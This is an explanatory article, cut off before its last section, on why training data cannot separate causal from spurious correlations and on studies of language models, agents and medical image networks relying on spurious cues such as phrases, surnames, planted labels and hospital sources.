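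Answering counterfactual questions requires still more detail. A structural causal model has an equation for each observed variable, which calculates its value from other variables and unobserved background factors. The model also gives the probabilities of those factors. An intervention replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value.

Model A does not determine a single counterfactual answer. The answer is 1 if the same background accident upsets the link whatever the value of $S$, and 0.9 if separate, unrelated accidents apply to high and low searches. An experiment could not distinguish these two versions of the model, because no one can run the same year twice.

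### What the hierarchy theorem says

The causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and colleagues prove, generalises the two-model table. It states that for almost every structural causal model $M^*$, another model with the same observed variables matches it on all observed probabilities but differs on the result of at least one intervention. In the exceptions, intervention collapses to association, and one could read causal effects directly from correlations. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being such an exception.

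The result has no exceptions for the step from association to intervention. For any model that contains a dependence between variables, we can construct another in which a single hidden variable produces all the observed values, as $H$ does in model B, and no observed variable affects any other.

If two variables are independent in the data, one may still affect the other. Suppose a patient's treatment and recovery depend on two fair coins. The patient receives the treatment only if the coins match, and recovers if the first coin is heads. The treatment would also cure patients whose first coin is tails and second is heads, but they never receive it. Treatment and recovery are independent in the records, yet treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50 to 75 per cent.

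The theorem does not rule out learning about causes from observations. It considers every possible causal model, and an investigator who can exclude some of them may get a definite answer. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) makes this point about restricting the class of models. In the logisticians example, a single assumption is enough. If $S$ affects $Y$ and they have no common cause, then

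$$P(Y=1 \mid do(S=1)) = P(Y=1 \mid S=1) = 0.9$$

If $S$ has no effect on $Y$, then

$$P(Y=1 \mid do(S=1)) = P(Y=1) = 0.5$$

Once someone has supplied a causal diagram, researchers can use the data to estimate the size of an effect. Bareinboim (2025) describes causal inference as a procedure that takes a question, a set of assumptions (such as the diagram) and data, and checks whether the assumptions and data determine an answer.

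The theorem concerns the information in the data, not a weakness of neural networks. It therefore applies equally to a human statistician, and more computing power does not help. The proof assumes that each variable has finitely many values and that causes do not run in loops. The theorem also covers only cases where the information is limited to observed probabilities, which is not true of every training set.

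### Held-out tests and confidence scores

Under either model A or model B, a random held-out part of the data has the same four combinations as the training part, in the same proportions apart from sampling error. The rule "predict that $Y$ equals $S$" is therefore right about 90 per cent of the time on both parts, whether or not searches create jobs.

Such a test can favour a model that uses the spurious feature. In the regression with freight and searches, the model that used both would have scored better on held-out data from the same years than the model that used only freight, the real cause.

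A model's confidence does not distinguish a causal link from a spurious one either. A model is calibrated if events it gives a 90 per cent probability happen 90 per cent of the time. A model that assigns 0.9 to $Y=1$ whenever $S=1$ is calibrated under both A and B. If someone then sets $S$ to 1 every year, the forecast is still 0.9, but under B the true frequency of $Y=1$ is 0.5. The average logarithmic loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, rises from 0.33 to 1.20, worse than the 0.69 from forecasting 0.5 every year.

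D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found a similar failure in networks that detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. Two networks differed only in the random seed of their final training stage, a number that determined arbitrary choices such as their starting weights. Their calibration was almost identical on the four camera types in the training data but clearly different on a fifth. Neither the developers' ordinary test nor the confidence scores on familiar cameras would have revealed the difference.

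### Many models with the same score

The two-model table shows that one predictor can fit two possible worlds. Many predictors can also fit the same world equally well. If every cow in a dataset stands on grass and every camel on sand, a rule based on shape and a rule based on the ground both get a perfect score. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same held-out performance. The random seed or a bias toward simple features then determines which model it returns.

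An epidemic model shows how large the consequences can be. In the standard equations, each infected person infects $\beta$ others a day at first and stays infectious for $D$ days on average. Early in an outbreak, cases grow at a rate of

$$\beta - \frac{1}{D}$$

and the data reveal only this difference. Values of $\beta = 0.3$ and $D = 10$ give a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so do $\beta = 1.2$ and $D = 1$. At the later peak, however, about 30 per cent of the population would be infected at once in the first case and 1.5 per cent in the second. Epidemiologists deal with this by adding outside knowledge, such as measurements of how long patients stay infectious.

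D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in image recognition by training fifty copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. Accuracy on held-out test images averaged 75.9 per cent with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points, so a developer would have considered the copies interchangeable. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, accuracy averaged 19.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict how it would compare with the others on the pixelated ones.

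Held-out accuracy is still informative when models differ greatly. A larger network with more pretraining scored 86.2 per cent on the ordinary test and 55.5 per cent on the pixelated images, far above the plausible range for the smaller networks. But pixelation also removes detail that any model might need, so it does not isolate a spurious correlation.

Choosing between correlated genetic variants is similar to choosing between a cause and its correlates. Neighbouring variants often occur together, so a model can use one in place of another. In one study, researchers built 1,000 linear models to predict pressure inside the eye, each using a different set of variants to represent the correlated groups. All the models performed similarly on British test data. Their performance varied far more on people the researchers classed as non-British, and the rank correlation between the models' performance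 on the two groups was only 0.135.

D'Amour and colleagues repeatedly trained BERT, a language model, to rate how similar two sentences are. The versions agreed with human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. The researchers also measured whether each version rated a sentence about, say, a doctor as more similar to one about a man or one about a woman. The correlation between these tendencies and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 across versions. They concluded that the task does not determine how much a model relies on gender.

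The experiments varied only a few arbitrary choices, so they probably understate how much equally accurate models can differ. They also suggest that models can avoid some reliance on spurious features without losing accuracy. In the freight regression, however, dropping the searches as a predictor makes predictions worse for as long as the link lasts.

### When a prediction needs the cause

Models A and B both give 90 per cent, so someone who wants to estimate a missing count of logisticians for an ordinary year does not need to choose between them. Removing a non-causal feature may make the estimate worse. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) reports such a loss of accuracy in its own tests, and cites Hardt and Kim's earlier finding that models restricted to causal variables predict less well.

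The choice matters to anyone who plans to act on $S$. An accurate forecast does not help the city decide whether to pay people to search.

The choice can also matter when conditions change unintentionally. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) represents distribution shifts as interventions on a causal model. Comparing models A and B shows why it helps to identify which part has changed. If a television catchphrase increases searches every year, the old prediction rule still works under model A but fails under model B, just as it would if the city had paid for the searches.

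If booms become more common in model B, however, the rule still works, because $S$ still equals $H$ and 90 per cent of years with high searches still have many logisticians. A causal link can also fail, for instance if employers in model A replace logisticians with software. A causal predictor is therefore reliable only under changes that do not alter the mechanism that produces $Y$, while a spurious one may remain reliable under changes that act through the common cause.

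Interventions do not naturally describe every shift. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, mention changes in how examples enter a dataset as an exception. For example, the people collecting images might stop favouring cows on grass.

### Finding causes without experiments

Observations can sometimes reveal the direction of a causal link if they include more variables. Suppose two unrelated things affect the number of searches for "I can't even", $S$: whether a popular sitcom uses the phrase, $W$, and whether phone companies cut their prices, $V$. Both correlate with $S$ but not with each other. If $S$ caused both, $W$ and $V$ would normally correlate, so the pattern suggests that they affect $S$ rather than the reverse.

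The sitcom helps to test the link between $S$ and $Y$. If searches cause hiring, $W$ correlates with $Y$, but the correlation disappears among years with the same level of searches. If a hidden boom affects both searches and hiring, $W$ is independent of $Y$ overall but correlates with it among years with the same level of searches. When searches are high and the sitcom has not used the phrase, a boom is a more likely explanation, so a large number of logisticians is also more likely.

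This reasoning assumes that causes do not run in loops. It also assumes faithfulness, which means that variables are independent in the data because causal links are missing, never because effects exactly cancel out. The treatment that would cure only people who never receive it violates faithfulness, because its effect does not show up in the records. Bareinboim and colleagues call assumptions of this kind arguably mild and note that they often make it possible to recover parts of a causal diagram.

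Some causal diagrams still cannot be told apart. Bareinboim and colleagues compare a chain in which $X$ affects $Z$ and $Z$ affects $Y$ with a chain that runs the other way. Both can produce identical data, and in both, $X$ and $Y$ are independent among cases with the same $Z$. If each step copies the previous value with a 10 per cent chance of error, setting $X$ to 1 gives $Y=1$ with a probability of 0.82 in the forward chain and 0.5 in the reversed one, where $X$ has no effect on $Y$. With only two correlated variables, independence patterns do not show the direction of causation.

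The shape of the noise can help where independence patterns do not. Let $X$ and $N$ each be +1 or −1 on the toss of a separate fair coin, and let

$$Y = X + N$$

Predicting $Y$ from $X$ leaves the error $N$, which is independent of $X$. The best linear prediction of $X$ from $Y$ is $Y/2$. Its error is 0 when $Y$ is 2 or −2, but +1 or −1 when $Y$ is 0, so the error depends on $Y$. An analyst who assumes that an effect equals a function of its cause plus independent noise can therefore conclude that $X$ causes $Y$.

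If $X$ and $N$ instead follow normal distributions, the errors are independent in both directions and so don't show which variable is the cause. In 2006, Shohei Shimizu and colleagues developed a method for finding the causal direction in straight-line relations with non-normal noise. In 2008, Patrik Hoyer and colleagues showed that the direction can usually be identified in curved relations, even with normal noise, provided the noise is additive.

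The basic versions of both methods assume that no hidden variable affects both $X$ and $Y$, but in model B one does. They could not help with the two-model table anyway, because exchanging $S$ and $Y$ leaves all four probabilities unchanged. The real data on logisticians has only nineteen values, which are smoothed and drifting, and that is far too few to test independence reliably.

Even when the data contain evidence of causal direction, using it does not lower the standard training loss. In the coin example, the model with the lowest squared error for predicting $X$ from $Y$ is still $Y/2$, although $Y$ is the effect. An analyst has to look for the pattern in the errors separately.

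### Data that contain experiments

Training data may also include records of interventions. Suppose model B is true, and a dataset covers 1,000 ordinary years and 100 in which a city official set $S$ by tossing a coin. If the records show which years were the official's, a model can learn that $Y$ matches $S$ 90 per cent of the time in ordinary years and 50 per cent of the time in the official's years. If they do not, it learns the average over all 1,100 years, about 86 per cent, which is wrong for both kinds of year.

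In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a network could learn how to experiment only by imitating recorded experiments. Each task in their main test involved five variables with a new set of causal links. An expert program set each variable in turn and observed the effects, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. During training, the network learned to predict the expert's actions but took none itself.

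In the training tasks, variable D never affected variable E, directly or indirectly, though the two could correlate through other variables. In the test tasks, D strongly influenced E. The network ran its own experiments, found the new link and achieved close to the best possible reward. Its choices matched the expert strategy more closely than they matched simple rules based on correlations or on the largest change it had observed.

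In another test, only five of ten variables were relevant, and a cue marked which ones. The network soon learned to experiment on exactly those five, even in combinations absent from the training data.

This does not contradict the hierarchy theorem, since the recordings contained the results of interventions and the network could intervene during the test. Lampinen and colleagues found that it failed to work out the links when it could only observe. The tasks were also small, the expert was nearly optimal, and the supply of recordings was unlimited. The results show that a network can learn from passive data how to find causes, but not that it can find the causes in a fixed table of searches and job counts.

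Language models train on text that describes many experiments, so a limit on learning from pure observation does not determine what they can learn.

### Agents that adapt to many shifts

Richens and Everitt prove that any agent able to adapt well to a large enough set of shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment, however it was trained. Their definition of an agent covers anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal, including a classifier choosing labels.

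The core of the proof is that an agent's decisions reveal what it would need to know about causes. Suppose an agent bets at even odds on whether $Y$ will be 1, without seeing $S$. With probability $p$, someone will set $S$ to 1, and otherwise someone will set $Y$ to 0. The agent knows $p$. The probability that $Y=1$ is then

$$p \times P(Y=1 \mid do(S=1))$$

which is $0.9p$ in model A and $0.5p$ in model B. An optimal agent in model A switches its bet to $Y=1$ once $p$ exceeds 0.56. In model B, it never has a reason to switch. By varying $p$ and watching for the switch, an observer can calculate the effect of $S$ on $Y$ from the agent's bets alone. Richens and Everitt extend this method to recover the whole causal diagram and its probabilities.

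The result also holds for nearly optimal agents, but the recovered model is then approximate and may miss weak links. When an agent falls only slightly short of the best possible reward, the error in the model's probabilities grows in proportion to that shortfall. Richens and Everitt recovered causal links from agents' decisions in simulations with 1,000 random environments and measured how the errors depended on the shortfall.

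The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent must perform well under interventions on every variable in the environment that matters to its goal, and under random mixtures of those interventions. The best decision must also depend on the environment, and the agent's decision must not affect the variables that determine its reward. The proof covers agents that know which shift has occurred. This makes the result stronger, because adapting to an unknown shift is at least as hard. The theorem does not hold for a few finely balanced environments. An agent that performs well under only some shifts may have learned only part of the causal model.

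The agent has "learned" a causal model only in the sense that its decisions across all shifts contain the same information as one. The theorem does not imply that the agent stores a causal diagram or could explain one.

The theorem also does not show that ordinary training produces such agents. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data do not identify, and therefore cannot adapt to all these shifts. In the betting example with $p = 0.8$, the probability that $Y=1$ is 0.72 under model A and 0.40 under model B, so the best bet differs between them. An agent trained only on the four observed probabilities cannot determine which bet to choose.

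## What spurious correlations have been found in trained models?

Researchers have found trained models relying on spurious correlations to compare sentences, rate reviews, choose tools, recall facts and read X-rays. In many of the clearest cases, the researchers planted the correlation themselves, so the results show what models can learn but not how often they learn it. Naturally occurring cases are harder to interpret because a model may not use a cue that its training data contains.

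### A cue in the data and a cue in use

A cue is a feature that is spuriously correlated with the right answer. A researcher can test whether a dataset contains a cue by trying to predict the answers from that feature alone. To show that a model relies on the cue, the researcher has to change the cue while keeping everything that should affect the answer, or keep the cue while changing what should affect the answer, and check how the model's output responds.

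The two tests can give different results. In the images with a handwritten digit above a car or truck, the type of vehicle predicted the label perfectly, but the networks did not use it.

Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024), in *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, looked for cues in nineteen multiple-choice benchmarks for language models, on subjects from metaphor to law. They fitted simple classifiers to counts of words and word pairs, or to readability scores. None of these should be enough to answer the questions. They measured success with Cohen's kappa:

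$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the share of correct answers and $P_e$ the share expected from guessing. With two possible answers, 80 per cent correct gives a kappa of 0.6. On nine of the nineteen benchmarks the best classifier scored above 0.2, and on two of them, about corporate lobbying and spatial reasoning, above 0.6.

Those results are evidence about the benchmarks, so Pacchiardi and colleagues also tested whether language models use the same patterns. They compared the accuracy of 44 models on questions the classifiers got right and on questions the classifiers got wrong. Models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer did somewhat better on the questions the classifiers got right, but after correction for multiple comparisons the p-values for these four developers were between 0.059 and 0.090, so none was significant at the 5 per cent level. Those questions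 may also simply be easier. Pacchiardi and colleagues call their evidence inconclusive and say that settling the matter would require changing the questions experimentally.

### Language inference

In language inference, a model reads a premise, such as "A dog runs in a field", and a hypothesis, such as "An animal is outside". It must decide whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. It should not be able to tell from the hypothesis alone.

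In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, Román Jaimes (2025) trained ELECTRA-Small, a compact language model, on SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 premise-hypothesis sentence pairs. The model labelled 89.4 per cent of held-out pairs correctly. A second model of the same design, trained without the premises, reached 61.6 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing.

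The cues come from the habits of the people who wrote the hypotheses. To write a contradiction, many simply denied the premise. The phrase "nobody is" occurs 1,784 times in the training data, always with the label "contradiction". Of the 1,718 occurrences of "a cat", 85 per cent have the same label, presumably because adding a cat to a scene without one is an easy way to make a false statement. Hypotheses containing "tall human" are almost always labelled neutral, since captions rarely mention anyone's height.

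To find such phrases, Román Jaimes gave each phrase $w$ and label $l$ a score:

$$\log\big(\text{count}(w,l)\big)\cdot\log\frac{P(l \mid w)}{P(l)}$$

The second factor measures how much more common the label is when the phrase is present. The phrase "nobody is" scores about 7.5 × 1.1 = 8.2. The phrase "in the" occurs 33,127 times, but only 42 per cent of those are contradictions, so it scores about 2.2. An older version of the score uses the count instead of its logarithm and ranks "in the" first.

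The phrase counts and the 61.6 per cent accuracy do not show that the first model uses these cues. A different model achieved that accuracy, and it had no other information to use. Román Jaimes suggests that any accuracy up to that level probably comes from spurious correlations, but a model that reads both sentences could get the same easy pairs right by comparing them.

The evidence of reliance comes from a contrast set, a collection of paired examples that differ slightly but have different correct labels. A language model edited the premises but not the hypotheses. For example, the hypothesis "The boys are outside" follows from a caption about boys jumping on an outdoor trampoline, but contradicts the caption if the trampoline is inside. Two language models checked every edit, and the set includes only edits that both accepted. Exactly half of the examples in the set with "nobody is"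 are contradictions.

The original model labelled 81.6 per cent of these examples correctly, but got both members right in only 63.5 per cent of the 468 pairs. Let $o$ be the share of pairs with exactly one right answer. Each such pair contributes half its examples to the accuracy, so

$$0.635 + \frac{o}{2} = 0.816, \qquad o = 0.362$$

Both answers are wrong in only about 0.3 per cent of pairs, compared with the roughly 3.4 per cent expected if mistakes on the two members were independent. A model that keeps its answer when the premise changes would produce this pattern, because the same answer cannot be right for both members.

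Mislabelled edits would also produce this pattern. But after further training on similar pairs, the model got both members right in 81.0 per cent of pairs, so bad labels are unlikely to explain all the failures. The contrast set contains only examples with the strongest cue phrases, so it shows that the model often fails when those phrases mislead, but not how much of the model's 89.4 per cent score depends on them.

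### Restaurant reviews and "ambiance"

Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, deliberately created a spurious correlation in a set of restaurant reviews. They selected the reviews so that every positive one mentioned ambiance and no negative one did. They then fine-tuned language models (trained existing models further) to rate each review from 0 to 4.

The test used 4,279 of the removed exceptions, such as a complaint that mentioned the ambiance. On average, the fine-tuned models followed the planted pattern in 40.3 per cent of them. This is evidence that the models relied on the pattern, but some of these ratings could be ordinary mistakes that happen to fit it. Africa and Mani also left out runs in which fine-tuning had failed to produce the unwanted behaviour.

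The main question was how consistency training would affect such a model. This training teaches a model to give similar outputs across repeated attempts or different versions of a prompt, usually without correct answers to learn from. One of the seven methods tested generates three answers to each prompt and trains the model on the answer to which it gave the highest average probability.

A simple calculation shows how this could make a spurious correlation stronger or weaker. Suppose that a model gives a complaint about a restaurant with lovely ambiance a rating of 4 with a probability of 0.6 and a rating of 1 otherwise. The method selects the 4 unless all three attempts produce a 1, so the training label is wrong with a probability of

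$$1 - 0.4^3 = 0.936$$

If the probability of the 4 is only 0.4, the training label is wrong with probability 0.4³ = 0.064. The method reinforces whichever answer the model already prefers, and agreement between attempts doesn't indicate which answer is right.

Consistency training reduced reliance on the ambiance cue in half of 173 runs, so it had no systematic effect. For the five methods that train on the model's own selected or revised answers, the average change ranged from a fall of 3.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.5. Training on a single answer per prompt, with no selection, also made little difference.

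The other two methods pair a prompt that contains a cue with the same prompt without it. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to produce similar outputs for both prompts, and reduced reliance on the cue by 13.2 points on average. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model to have similar internal values for both prompts, and increased reliance by 9.5 points on average. Each average comes from only 20 runs, and neither result was statistically significant.

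Larger models may respond differently. In models with 70 billion parameters, the five answer-based methods reduced reliance in nine of ten runs, by an average of 25.5 points. Africa and Mani treat this result as exploratory because they ran only one random seed at that size.

### Needless tool calls

An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as searching the web or running a program. Agents can learn spurious correlations about which action to take, and these are easy to overlook because the final answer may still be correct.

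In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, as an agent. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which web search is useful, and 500 maths problems, for which a Python interpreter is useful. They used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results and makes the behaviour that led to them more likely. In each run, they added one cue to every factual question and to none of the maths problems. One of these cues was a made-up label that looked like an entry in a web index but had no bearing on whether a question required a search.

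The trained agent then received new maths problems with and without the cue. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems, and DeepMath is harder.

| Cue | Maths problems | Search rate without cue | Search rate with cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index label | GSM8K | 0.9% | 40.1% |
| Web-index label | DeepMath | 2.7% | 22.6% |
| "Reference" tag | GSM8K | 1.2% | 21.3% |
| "Reference" tag | DeepMath | 1.8% | 9.5% |
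| Instruction to mark the final answer | GSM8K | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Instruction to mark the final answer | DeepMath | 1.7% | 23.4% |

This is direct evidence that the agent relied on the cue, because only the cue changed between versions of each problem. This reliance also required the correlation in the training data. When Yang and colleagues trained the agent without any cues, adding one at test time raised the search rate by at most 1.8 percentage points.

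The web-index habit would have been hard to detect from accuracy alone, because on GSM8K the label raised the search rate by 39.2 points but reduced accuracy only from 84.4 to 83.0 per cent. The instruction to mark the final answer reduced accuracy more, from 93.4 to 81.6 per cent.

The agent's reward depended only on its final answer. For a question $x$, the expected reward is

$$P(R=1 \mid x) = \sum_T \pi(T \mid x)\,P(R=1 \mid x, T)$$

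where $\pi(T \mid x)$ is the probability that the agent chooses tool $T$. If the agent would solve a maths problem 84 per cent of the time with or without a search, the sum is 0.84 however often it searches. Training then has no reason to discourage the search.

Programming cues had little effect. When the maths problems carried a Python-style label in training, adding the label to factual questions barely changed how often the agent ran Python. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to competence. The agent had learned when to search but had made little progress with Python, so the cue had no useful habit to trigger. Over 30 training steps, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 per cent, while its accuracy on the maths problems stayed between about 45 and 50 per cent.

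The meaning of the cue also mattered. Programming labels attached to factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the agent had learned to search well, so competence does not seem to be enough by itself to produce a large effect. But the comparison includes only one task that the agent learned and one that it did not, so other differences between the tasks could also explain the result.

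The effect appeared only when the correlation was strong. With the instruction to mark the final answer as the cue, searches on DeepMath increased by 21.7 points when all the cued training questions were factual, and by about 12 points when 80 or 90 per cent were. At 70 per cent, they did not increase. This looks like a threshold, but its exact position is uncertain because each result comes from a single training run.

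### Surnames and invented facts

A language model may guess a person's birthplace from their surname even if that person never appeared in its training data. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied how such guesses affect the detection of hallucinations, false statements that a language model presents as fact.

They created profiles of 20,000 imaginary people, with details such as birth city, university and employer, and trained small language models on half of them. With probability $\rho$, a person's surname determined an attribute, and otherwise they drew its value at random. If an attribute has $m$ possible values, the probability that it matches the surname is therefore

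$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}$$

With 100 possible birth cities, this is 1 per cent when $\rho = 0$ and about 90 per cent when $\rho = 0.9$.

The models' reliance on surnames was tested with questions about people who were not in the training data. The models had no facts about these people to recall, so the surname was the only basis for their answers. As $\rho$ increased, they more often gave the answer that matched the surname.

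Many methods of detecting hallucinations assume that a model's confidence is lower when its answer is made up. When surname and city are unrelated ($\rho = 0$), an ideal predictor would give each of the 100 cities a probability of 1 per cent for an unknown person. A rule that flags answers with a probability below 50 per cent would then catch every made-up answer. When $\rho = 0.9$, the same predictor would give the city associated with the surname a probability of about 90 per cent, so the rule would miss every made-up answer that names that city.

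In the experiments, detection also became worse as the correlation grew stronger, both for methods based on the model's probabilities and for classifiers that read its internal values. The same happened when Wang and colleagues added the invented profiles to the training of an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters.

Models trained to reply "I don't know" to questions about unknown people did so less often when the spurious correlation was strong. They also recalled fewer facts about the people they did know. Increasing model size from about 100 million to 1 billion parameters did not solve either problem.

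For a simplified type of model, a fixed confidence threshold provably fails wherever the correlation holds, if the model generalises well. A model that only memorised its training examples would be easy to check, because it would show no confidence about new cases, but it would also be useless for them.

The evidence from larger commercial and open models is less direct. Wang and colleagues gave factual questions to GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models. No one had planted a cue, so they used Wikipedia to estimate how closely the names and terms in each question were associated with those in the model's answer. If $A$ is the set of articles that mention one term and $B$ the set that mention the other, the measure is

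$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

which is 0 if the terms never share an article and 1 if they always do. When the association was stronger, the models reported more confidence and repeated the same answer more consistently. For the two smaller models, most detection methods did little better than chance on the most closely associated group.

In one example, the model was asked which academic society had elected the computer scientist Sarita Vikram Adve in 2020. It named the Association for Computing Machinery instead of the correct answer, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. The measure for "computer scientist" is 0.0785 with the wrong answer and 0.0099 with the right one.

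This is consistent with the model relying on the association but does not prove it, because frequently linked terms may differ from others in many ways, such as how famous they are. A direct test would be to remove the words "computer scientist" from the question and check whether the answer changes.

### Sentence form

The grammatical form of a question can also act as a cue. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025), Chantal Shaib and colleagues studied correlations between a sentence's pattern of parts of speech and its subject area. If most geography questions in the training data share one pattern, a model may rely on that pattern instead of the question's meaning when it answers.

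Researchers planted correlations between grammatical patterns and subject areas in a synthetic dataset, then trained OLMo-2 models, an open family, on it. These correlations could make the models less accurate on factual questions. In the best-known example, a model answers "France" to the meaningless question "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which has the same grammatical pattern as "Where is Paris located?". The word "Paris" may also have prompted the answer, so this example alone does not isolate the effect of grammar.

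They also looked for the effect without planting anything, using part of FlanV2, an existing collection of instructions and answers, and found it in OLMo-2, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4o. GPT-4o's training data are not public, so the test gives evidence about the model's behaviour, but they could not trace that behaviour to a correlation in the data.

### Medical images

The medical cases are older, but their cues occurred naturally in the data. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai images and about 1 per cent of the NIH images showed pneumonia, so an image's source was a cue to the diagnosis. A network could identify that source more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

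The source of an image was a strong cue to whether the patient had the disease. Sorting patients by hospital alone would score 0.86 on a ranking scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. The network trained on both sources scored 0.93 on new images from those sources but only 0.82 on images from Indiana University.

The fall at Indiana is only weak evidence that the network relied on the cue, because Indiana's patients and equipment may have differed in other ways. Zech and colleagues got stronger evidence by varying the strength of this naturally occurring cue. They selected training images so that pneumonia was either equally common at both sources or ten times as common at one of them. The tenfold difference improved the network's score on new images from the same sources, but not on images from Indiana.

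In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues found a similar problem in networks that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. In some training sets, the positive images came from one source and the negative images from another. One network's score fell from almost 1 on held-out images from the same sources to about 0.7 on images from other hospitals. Maps of the pixels that most affected its predictions highlighted printed markers and the edges of the images as well as the lungs.

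In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided refried beans or beer. They deliberately chose targets with no plausible link to the knee, yet the networks reached an AUC of 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. The researchers linked the predictions to confounders that were detectable in the images. Removing or adjusting a single visible feature did not solve the problem.

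### Planted and natural correlations

Researchers planted the ambiance, tool and surname cues, as well as the sentence patterns in Shaib's synthetic data. The pictures in the Waterbirds benchmark are also artificial. The phrases in language inference, the word patterns in benchmarks and the differences between hospitals all arose unintentionally.

It is easier to show that a model relies on a spurious cue when researchers plant the cue themselves. They know the cue is irrelevant, can add or remove it, and can compare the result with a model trained without it. With natural cues, it may be unclear whether the cue is irrelevant. Surnames, for example, carry some information about where people were born, so using them is a reasonable way to guess a birthplace but a poor way to recall it.

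But planted correlations are poor evidence of how common the problem is, because the experimenter chooses their strength. The effect on tool use largely disappeared when the correlation fell to 70 per cent, and many natural correlations may be weaker than that. Others are as strong as planted ones, such as the phrase "Nobody is" in SNLI, which always signals a contradiction. But that phrase occurs in only about 0.3 per cent of the training pairs, so a model trained without premises needs many such phrases to reach 61.6 per cent accuracy.

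The natural cases are not a representative sample either, since researchers tend to study datasets in which they already suspect a cue. The closest thing to a survey is the finding that simple features predict answers in nine of nineteen benchmarks, but this only counts datasets that contain cues, and the benchmarks were not chosen at random. To estimate how often models rely on such cues, researchers would have to choose tasks without regard to any suspected cue and then alter the cues in each one, which none of these studies did.

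## Can a language model recognise a meaningless correlation when shown one?

A language model can often recognise a meaningless correlation from the names of the two variables, because it has learned from text that zombies, for example, have nothing to do with athletics. When the variables are only letters, models have done much worse at working out which causal claims follow from the statistics. Some will present an absurd correlation as cause and effect when a user asks for a catchy headline.

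A model can have background knowledge, skill at causal inference or resistance to misleading requests without having the other two. Together, five studies from 2023 to 2025 cover all three abilities. The models tested were released by mid-2025, so the results do not show how well models from 2026 would do.

### Knowledge from text

In *Large Language Models for Constrained-Based Causal Discovery* (2024), Cohrs, Varando and colleagues tested GPT-4 on fifteen pairs of variables from Vigen's collection. They asked the model whether the two variables in each pair were statistically independent, and told it to answer from available knowledge, not from data. They collected twenty answers for each pair and took a majority vote.

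GPT-4 judged 13 of the 15 pairs independent. For nine of them, including Nicolas Cage films and drownings in swimming pools, all its answers agreed. Across the whole study, which also covered subjects such as lung cancer, more than 70 per cent of its verdicts were that the variables were dependent, so it was not simply calling everything independent. But these pairs are among the most famous on Vigen's site, and GPT-4's training text may have included them as examples of spurious correlations, so obscure pairs would be a harder test.

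This kind of success does not solve the problem that a causal link and a hidden common cause can produce the same data. If someone relabelled the zombie searches and the Florida athletes as X and Y, the nineteen pairs of values would stay the same, but GPT-4 would have no basis for an answer. Its knowledge is also limited to what people have already found out and written down. A model trained only on medical texts from 1975 would probably call bacteria and stomach ulcers unrelated, because doctors at the time blamed stress and acid.

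### Chicken and crude oil

The clearest exception among the fifteen pairs was chicken consumption per person and US crude oil imports. Sixteen of GPT-4's twenty answers rejected independence, whereas coin tosses would produce sixteen or more rejections only about 0.6 per cent of the time. The other exception, Japanese car sales and suicides by car crash, had a vote of 12 to 8, which coin tosses would match or exceed 25 per cent of the time. In one answer about chicken and oil, GPT-4 wrote that oil prices affect the cost of transport and feed, and so the price of chicken, and that inflation and economic growth affect what people can afford. It concluded that it could not be confident of "absolute independence".

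Whether this was an error depends on what "independent" refers to. If it refers to the recorded values, GPT-4 was right about the chicken pair and wrong about the thirteen pairs it called independent, because Vigen selected every pair for its correlation. Cohrs and colleagues point out that a test on the data would find dependence in all of them. But the prompt ruled out using data, and a strong correlation in one short record does not prove dependence, since independent random walks are often strongly correlated too.

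If "independent" refers to the processes behind the numbers, GPT-4 was right as long as something connects chicken and oil, even if only a common cause. Some connection seems likely, and Cohrs and colleagues count the answer as correct. But the answer does not settle whether the correlation is spurious, because if economic growth drives both quantities, they are dependent even though neither causes the other.

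GPT-4's argument also explains this particular match poorly. It does not predict whether people would eat more or less chicken when oil imports rise, so it would fit either result. Inflation and growth affect nearly every economic quantity, presumably including margarine consumption, yet GPT-4 called margarine and the divorce rate in Maine independent in 19 of 20 answers. Even if oil prices have a small effect on chicken consumption, data dredging is a simpler explanation for such a close match.

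Cohrs and colleagues suggest using a model's knowledge as a safeguard for statistical tests. In a search like Vigen's, it would still let through many meaningless correlations. Suppose one correlated pair in a thousand reflects a real link, and a model accepts every real link but also 2 in 15 of the others. It would then accept about 134 of every 1,000 pairs, only one of which would reflect a real link.

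### Inference with the names removed

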